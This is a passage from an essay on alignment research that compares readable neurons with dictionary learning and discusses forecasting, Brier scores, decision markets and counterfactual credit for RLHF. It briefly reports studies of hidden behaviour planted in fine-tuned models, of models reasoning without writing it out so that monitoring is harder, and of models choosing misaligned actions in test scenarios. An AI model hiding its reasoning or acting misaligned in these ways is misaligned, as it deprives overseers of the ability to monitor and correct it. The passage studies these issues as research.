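They read these outputs with the J-lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced to show which concepts a model is ready to put into words. This part of the result came from the method and from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that was ordinary when Meta released it in 2024, so the readable outputs didn't require a 2026 frontier model.

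The 1% isn't comparable with OpenAI's 1.7% or Cammarata's 90%, because each measures something different. A better comparison would take GPT-2 and a recent model, explain neurons in both with the 2023 procedure and with today's agents, and judge all four sets of explanations by the same standard. This would show how much of the difference came from the network, how much came from the explaining method, and whether the two interact.

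Readable neurons are not always the best tool. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Simple probes trained on labels remain hard to beat at detection with either neurons or dictionaries. The neurons steered behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in fine-tuned models.

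### How much credit dictionary learning keeps

If neurons were mostly readable all along, the strongest original reason for dictionary learning has weakened. Cammarata thinks researchers turned to decomposition because they had misread their own evidence. He and Chris Olah found the circuit that became the standard example of superposition, in which a car feature seemed to be spread across a set of dog neurons. He now says that no later part of the network reads that combination, so it wasn't a hidden car feature. Researchers could presumably have checked this without stronger AI models.

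If the field would otherwise have corrected that mistake early and kept studying neurons, dictionary learning may deserve little credit and may have delayed progress. But it isn't clear that studying neurons directly would have got far in 2023. A human rater could make nothing of the median neuron in Anthropic's small model, and GPT-4 did badly at explaining GPT-2's neurons. The recent descriptions came from agents that run their own experiments, which nobody had at the time. The right comparison is with neuron research using the tools of 2023, which might have produced less than dictionary learning did.

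Another reply is that MLP neurons are only part of a model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, does expect something like superposition in the residual stream, where there is much more need for compression. Researchers would still need a way to separate overlapping concepts there. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, also expects the residual stream, MLPs and attention to need different tools. For the residual stream he favours a method that finds groups of related directions and avoids some of the problems of sparse autoencoders. On this view, the programme gets credit for working on the right problem, but not necessarily for the tool that solves it.

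The programme's influence is easier to show than its benefit. A review posted with *Towards Monosemanticity* calls sparse autoencoders one of the most important recent developments in the field and says they shaped much of its research. Cammarata would agree that they were influential, and much of his complaint is about that influence. Some of it has led to new methods, though. Kantamneni, whose tests of sparse autoencoders were so discouraging, later co-led Anthropic's work on natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*).

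The best remaining argument for sparse autoencoders is that they can suggest what to look for when nobody has a hypothesis, as in the regulation example. Neurons are now an alternative for this purpose, since they need no labels or extra training. The most useful test would compare neurons and dictionaries on the same hidden behaviours, with the same investigator and number of attempts. Until someone runs it, there is a good case that dictionary learning made large models partly readable in 2024, but a weak case that it was the only way to do so or that it produced better safety tools than simpler methods.

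Anthropic's interpretability team no longer prioritizes complete decomposition. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now concentrates on research likely to help safety work within about 18 months, such as monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words. The team changed its focus partly because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. More capable models make explanations easier to produce, but they also make it riskier to rely on what a model writes, so an interpretability method that works could be more useful on the next generation of models than on this one.

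## Why a correct forecast does not show that an agenda made a difference

Supporters of an agenda sometimes also point to forecasts they made years ago that came true. A good forecasting record is a reason to trust someone's understanding of a field, but it is much weaker evidence about what the agenda changed, because a forecast's score depends only on the stated probability and on what happened.

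### Two forecasters with the same score

The usual score is the Brier score, which Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed for weather forecasts. For a single yes-or-no question, the modern version is

$$(p - o)^2$$

where $p$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. (Brier also added the squared gap for the opposite outcome, so his figures are twice as large.)

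If the true probability is $q$, the expected score splits much as it did for model calibration:

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The first part is zero only when $p = q$, so forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe. Neither part depends on why the event is likely.

A score also means little until we compare it with what a simple rule would get. In Brier's example, it rained on three of ten occasions. The actual forecasts scored about 0.10 on the modern version of his scale, where lower is better, and saying "30%" every time would have scored 0.21. In alignment, a simple rule might be that each new model will do better than the last on automated audits. Someone could have built a good record in 2025 by following that rule, with no opinion about what caused the improvement.

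Suppose that in 2019 Ana and Ben each assign a probability of 0.9 to the statement "leading labs will train models with human feedback by 2023". Ana thinks this will happen because of the small group pursuing the agenda. Ben thinks labs will want the method for their products and will develop it no matter who works on it now.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the event | 0.9 | 0.9 |
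| Probability if the group disbands in 2019 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Impact of the group, as each sees it | 80 percentage points | None |
| Brier score after the event happens | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Ana and Ben disagree only in the second row, which nobody can score because the group didn't disband. They would still have the same score after a thousand more questions of this kind, as long as the research went ahead every time.

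### Four combinations

A forecast can be right or wrong whether the agenda's impact is large or small. The history of RLHF and its successors includes a plausible example of each of the four combinations.

| | Large impact | Small impact |
|---|---|---|
| Right forecast | Habryka argued before ChatGPT that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling AI products | Christiano expected labs to adopt RLHF sooner or later, with or without his group |
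| Wrong forecast | Leike thought early RLHF might well fail | Christiano expected debate and decomposition to work on much smaller models than they needed |

The top row depends on the unresolved dispute over ChatGPT, in which Habryka and Christiano used different comparators.

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike recalls having serious doubts when he started the 2017 project on learning from human preferences. Generative adversarial networks, another new technique, had taken many researchers several years to make stable. The method, RLHF, worked anyway, even on Atari games and with feedback from real people. Its impact was large compared with having no method at all.

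A researcher who gives an agenda a 10% chance of success and sees it succeed gets a Brier score of 0.81 on that question, close to the worst possible score of 1. Working on the agenda may still have been the best decision of that researcher's career. Researchers who take on risky projects should expect cases like this.

### Forecasts with and without funding

An obvious fix is to ask for two forecasts, one for agendas that receive funding and one for agendas that don't, and to treat the difference as the effect of funding. Some grantmakers already collect some of these forecasts. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports that staff at Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, often state how likely a grantee is to reach a milestone by some date. GiveWell, which directs money to charities, made 660 grant-related forecasts between 2021 and 2023 and later reviewed the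 198 that had results.

Such records can show whether grantmakers are overconfident. Prieto also hopes they will help staff predict what would happen if they made one grant instead of another. That is harder, because a forecast about a grant is scored only on what the grantee did with the money, not on what the grantee would have done without it.

Forecasting both funded and unfunded agendas doesn't fix this, even when every forecast is accurate. Suppose a funder chooses among 120 agendas, half on easy problems and half on hard ones. Agendas on easy problems succeed 70% of the time and those on hard problems 10%, whether or not anyone funds them. The funder prefers easy problems, so agendas on them make up five-sixths of the funded group and one-sixth of the unfunded group.

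| | Easy problems | Hard problems | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded | 35 of 50 succeed | 1 of 10 succeeds | 36 of 60, or 60% |
| Unfunded | 7 of 10 succeed | 5 of 50 succeed | 12 of 60, or 20% |

A forecaster who gives every funded agenda a 60% chance of success and every unfunded one a 20% chance is perfectly calibrated. Yet funding has no effect here, even though funded agendas succeed 40 percentage points more often. Of the 120 agendas, 40% would have succeeded whether the funder had supported all of them or none.

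The forecaster who uses the funding decision gets an average Brier score of 0.20, while one who ignores it and says 40% every time gets 0.24. The funding decision improves the forecasts because it indicates which problems are easy, but the better score makes it more tempting to conclude, mistakenly, that the agenda made a difference.

Forecasters estimate $P(\text{success} \mid \text{funded})$, the success rate among funded agendas. Credit depends on $P(\text{success} \mid do(\text{fund}))$, the success rate if someone funds agendas regardless of what they are like. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, by the blogger Dynomight, uses vitamin D to illustrate the difference. People with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D helps a little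 at most.

In the invented example, an analyst could remove the false effect by comparing easy problems only with other easy problems. But real funders also choose based on interviews, reputations and hunches that outsiders can't record. The bias can also hide a real benefit. If a funder seeks out hard, neglected problems, it could double its grantees' chances of success, and they could still succeed less often than the agendas it turned down.

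### Decision markets and the case for some chance

Economists and computer scientists know this problem from decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed as a way to choose between actions. Traders bet on the result of each possible action, the decision-maker chooses one after seeing the prices, and bets on the others are refunded. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, an early critique, pointed out that these prices don't necessarily reflect the actions' effects.

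The cancelled bets also give experts a reason to lie. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager choosing between two developers. The market forecasts a 60% chance that developer A will finish on time and an 80% chance for developer B. An expert who believes the right figures are 70% and 80% can improve only A's forecast. If the expert is honest, the manager hires B and the expert earns nothing. But if the expert raises A's forecast to 70% and pushes B's below that, the manager hires A, the false bets on B are cancelled, and the expert is rewarded for improving A's forecast.

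Chen and colleagues prove that a market can reward honesty strictly only if every action has some chance of being chosen. Their remedy is to divide the score for each action by the probability $d_a$ of taking it. The expert's expected score is then

$$\sum_a d_a \cdot \frac{1}{d_a}\, s_a = \sum_a s_a$$

where $s_a$ is the expected score for the forecast about action $a$. The probabilities cancel, so the expert gains nothing by steering the decision. If the manager hires A only one time in ten, the score for A counts ten times as much when it happens.

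*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that this remedy sometimes requires the decision-maker to take an action that is worse according to the forecasts. Doing so less often raises the multiplier on the scores, which increases the most the decision-maker could have to pay.

Random choice also removes the false effect of funding, provided that the forecasts are about the randomly chosen cases. Suppose the funder decides 5% of cases by coin toss and the rest as before. Across all 120 agendas, the expected success rates for funded and unfunded agendas move only from 60% and 20% to 59% and 21%. Among the 5% alone, both rates are 40%, which is correct because funding has no effect in this example.

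Dynomight's version, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, counts bets only when the decision is random. The decision-maker rolls a 20-sided die. On any number from 1 to 19, all bettors get their money back and the decision-maker chooses freely. On a 20, the bets count and a coin toss decides. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests a less harmful way to randomize. He would randomly reject about 5% of the changes that a market had approved, since missing a good change usually does less damage than making a bad one. This gives unbiased estimates of what happens after rejection, but estimates of what happens after approval could still be biased.

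*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that making a small fraction of decisions at random doesn't fix these markets. If all bets count, the prices hardly change, as in the move from 60% to 59%. If only bets on the random decisions count, people with a stake in the outcome can manipulate prices cheaply, because they usually get their money back. In the essay's example, bets count 1% of the time and the decision-maker usually follows the prices. A company seeking a contract could then risk almost 160 times the contract's value on misleading bets and still expect to come out ahead.

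In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson replies that the bias arises only when new information appears after traders set prices and the decision-maker then uses it. He accepts the result of an experiment that followed this order. One coin landed heads 60% of the time. Another had a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails, and the organiser would reveal which before the market closed. People paid much more for bets on the second coin because they expected a refund if it turned out to always land tails. Hanson advises letting insiders trade and deciding at a fixed time, before any new information comes out.

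That may work for a company's board, but it suits research grants poorly, because grantmakers learn a lot about a team after outsiders have made their forecasts. Manipulation matters less if the aim is to learn what funding does and the forecasts don't control the money. The small number of agendas is a bigger obstacle. To detect a difference between success rates of 60% and 40% four times out of five, a funder would need about 95 agendas in each group, and there probably aren't 190 comparable alignment agendas. A funder could toss a coin between proposals it ranks about equally and lose little, but the results would apply only to borderline proposals.

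### Forecasts that change what they predict

Public forecasts can also affect the outcomes they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces this worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an influential economic forecast would alter the economy it described. Some forecasts help make themselves true, as when a website predicts that a visitor will like a video and therefore displays it prominently. Others undermine themselves, as when so many drivers respond to a report of a clear road that it becomes congested.

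Forecasts about alignment could work either way. A confident one might attract money and talented people to an agenda. It might also persuade researchers that a problem no longer needs them, which is roughly why Garriga-Alonso left the field. Suppose that publishing a probability $p$ that researchers will solve some problem changes the actual probability to

$$R(p) = 0.8 - 0.5p$$

A published forecast of 90% leads so many people to leave that the chance of success falls to 35%. The only forecast that matches the chance it produces is about 53%, the solution to $p = 0.8 - 0.5p$. A forecast of 20% would be badly calibrated but would raise the chance of success to 70%. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) similarly concludes, in a far more general setting, that calibrated forecasts are always achievable when forecasts affect outcomes, but are not always desirable.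 A forecaster could therefore have an excellent record and still have a harmful influence.

One solution is to forecast the outcome separately for each response. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified Covid example. A forecast of many cases leads to social distancing, which prevents them, while a forecast of few cases leads to no distancing and many cases, so no single forecast can be right. But a forecast of many cases without distancing and few cases with it is right whatever the government does, as long as the forecast affects cases only through distancing.

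But we can test only half of that pair. Boeken and colleagues call a conditional forecast observationally correct if it is right about the conditions that can occur once the forecaster has published it, and counterfactually correct if it is right about the conditions that can't. They also prove that ordinary scoring rules don't, in general, reward correct forecasts in these settings. If an agenda went ahead, the untested half is what would have happened without it, and we can't calculate the agenda's impact from the tested half alone.

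In AI, this influence can also take an unusual route, because language models train on what people write about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on the same web text but with different amounts of material about AI. When given two actions to choose from, the model trained on the unaltered text chose the misaligned one in 45% of test scenarios. Removing most discussion of AI from the training text reduced this to 31%. Adding invented documents in which AI systems behave well, which made up about 1% of the training text, reduced it to 9%.

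Gloomy forecasts about AI might then help cause the behavior they describe, but the evidence is mixed. Adding documents about misbehaving AI to the training data raised the rate of misbehavior from 45% to 51% on scenarios like those in the documents, and had no effect on a separate set of scenarios. After identical post-training, the model trained on these documents behaved better than the one trained without them. The benefit of adding examples of well-behaved AI was much larger than the initial harm from the bad examples, and it lasted through post-training.

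### Right about the method, wrong about the scale

One of Christiano's own forecasts is hard to mark simply as right or wrong. He expected work on debate and decomposition to become interesting with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he called this a big miscalculation, off by "about 2 orders of magnitude", or a factor of roughly 100. In debate, AI systems argue against each other while a person judges. Decomposition breaks a hard question into parts that people can check with AI help. Both are meant to let humans supervise systems whose work they couldn't judge unaided.

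Scoring is fairer if forecasters give the probability that a method will work at each of several model scales. Suppose the method turns out to need 100 times the scale of a reference model. An optimist expected it to work at a small scale, a sceptic doubted it would work at all, and a third forecaster expected it to work only at a large scale.

| Does the method work at this scale? | Optimist | Sceptic | Late-scale forecaster |
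|---|---|---|---|
| Reference scale (no) | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 times larger (no) | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 100 times larger (yes) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Average Brier score | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.04 |

The late-scale forecaster clearly scores best. The sceptic scores better than the optimist even though the method works. If we add a fourth question about a scale 1,000 times larger, and the optimist and the sceptic both repeat their last answers, the optimist's average improves to 0.29 and the sceptic's worsens to 0.41. Which of the two looks better depends on the scales chosen, so reporting each row is more informative than reporting the average.

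The error about scale matters more for judging the agenda's impact than for judging whether the method works. Suppose a team starts in 2018, and other researchers would start in 2022 and need a year. If the method works on 2018 models and the team has it running in 2019, the agenda brings it forward by four years, from 2023 to 2019. If the method works only on 2022 models, the agenda brings it forward by at most one year. A 2018 forecast that the method would work by 2025 is correct in both cases, so its accuracy doesn't show how much time the agenda saved.

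This error supports Christiano's view that the work could have waited, but another of his errors is a reason to start early. He planned to apply RLHF to language models by mid-2018 and to build a first prototype of amplification, a form of decomposition, by the end of that year. He says both schedules were about 2.5 times too optimistic. If groundwork takes that much longer than people expect, a team that waits until the models are ready will be late. Starting early makes the most sense for slow preparation that doesn't depend on the model, such as building infrastructure, and the least for repeatedly trying to make a method work on models that are too weak for it.

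### Measuring impact in time

Forecasts usually have a deadline, and the choice of deadline can make the same agenda look decisive or useless. If a method arrives in 2022 but would have arrived in 2024 without the agenda, the agenda looks decisive when the deadline is 2023 and useless when it is 2025.

| Does the method exist by the end of | With the agenda | Without it | Apparent impact |
|---|---|---|---|
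| 2021? | No | No | None |
| 2023? | Yes | No | The whole result |
| 2025? | Yes | Yes | None |

In every row, the agenda brought the method forward by two years. That figure doesn't depend on the deadline, and it is more useful to a funder, who can ask what two extra years of the method were worth.

Christiano made an estimate of this kind when he guessed that his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. In the same footnote to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he guessed that he had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent from 2017 to 2020. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He thought this might put him among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI, though not in the top ten.

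Christiano's estimate concerns the arrival of powerful AI, which he treated as a possible downside of the work, so it doesn't measure the time gained on alignment. The estimate could be right even if RLHF also reached users a year earlier than it would have otherwise. Judging the agenda requires a separate figure for each effect, and Christiano gave none for the time gained on alignment.

Time gained is a poor measure of a method's effect when something irreversible happens before the method would otherwise have arrived. A method that arrives a week before a developer deploys a dangerous model could matter more than one that arrives two years early in a quiet period. Time gained also misses lasting changes of direction, as when an early method becomes the standard and a better one is never tried. For most post-training methods, though, someone else would probably have done something similar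 later, so the length of that delay accounts for most of the method's effect.

### Forecasts that do bear on credit

Some forecasts can help with attribution because they predict the outcome of a fixed-model comparison, in which a developer sees the result both with and without a method. The predicted difference can then be scored directly. This isn't possible for a funding decision, since a funder either supports an agenda or doesn't, and only one outcome can be observed. Tice and colleagues ran such a comparison even for a method applied in pre-training, using about 20,000 GPU-hours per model. They also found that adding the good examples only in the last 10% of base-model training gave most of the benefit, which would reduce the compute such experiments need.

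A forecast of this kind should follow three rules:

1. Name the comparator, such as no method or the next-best method at the same cost.
2. Fix the model, so that both versions start from the same weights and differ in nothing except the method.
3. Resolve the question with an experiment that removes the method, on a test chosen beforehand.

Precise wording matters as well. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for lessons in past forecasts of ten years or more and found that many were too imprecise for anyone to judge. "Learning from human preferences will turn out to be important for safety" has the same defect. Its author could claim success in almost any future. A version that bears on credit might read:

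> By the end of 2027, a named research group will train two assistants from the same open base model of at least 100 billion parameters, using the same set of good conversations. One will then receive RLHF, and the other will receive further training on good conversations that cost as much to collect as the RLHF preference data. On 500 audit scenarios that neither assistant trained on, the RLHF version will misbehave at least five percentage points less often. The probability that all of this happens is 65%.

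This forecast compares RLHF with the alternative that Christiano thought worked nearly as well. To find out whether the benefit depends on scale, the group should run the same comparison on a model a tenth of the size and assign a separate probability to that result. It should also train several copies of each version, because a single run can be unusually good or bad.

Before the forecasts come in, someone must commit to running the experiment. If developers remove only the methods they expect to look good, the selection problem from the funding example will recur. Dynomight's plan for medical and social trials would also work here. A funder collects 100 proposed trials, invites bets on all of them, runs a random 5% exactly as written, and uses the betting prices to choose another 10%.

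The experiment's result is the evidence about the method, regardless of what anyone predicted. Forecasters' scores are useful for identifying people who can tell in advance what a method will add. Their judgement deserves some extra weight on methods that nobody has tested this way, though less on questions about history, such as whether another lab would have invented RLHF.

Removing a method from a model also doesn't show how soon someone else would have found it. A closer test would take researchers who don't know the agenda's ideas and time how long they take to find an equivalent. Anthropic's test of its AI agents without a literature survey was a little like this, but the agents had presumably learned much of that literature in pre-training. A proper version would need a model trained only on text from before the agenda began, yet capable enough to do the research.
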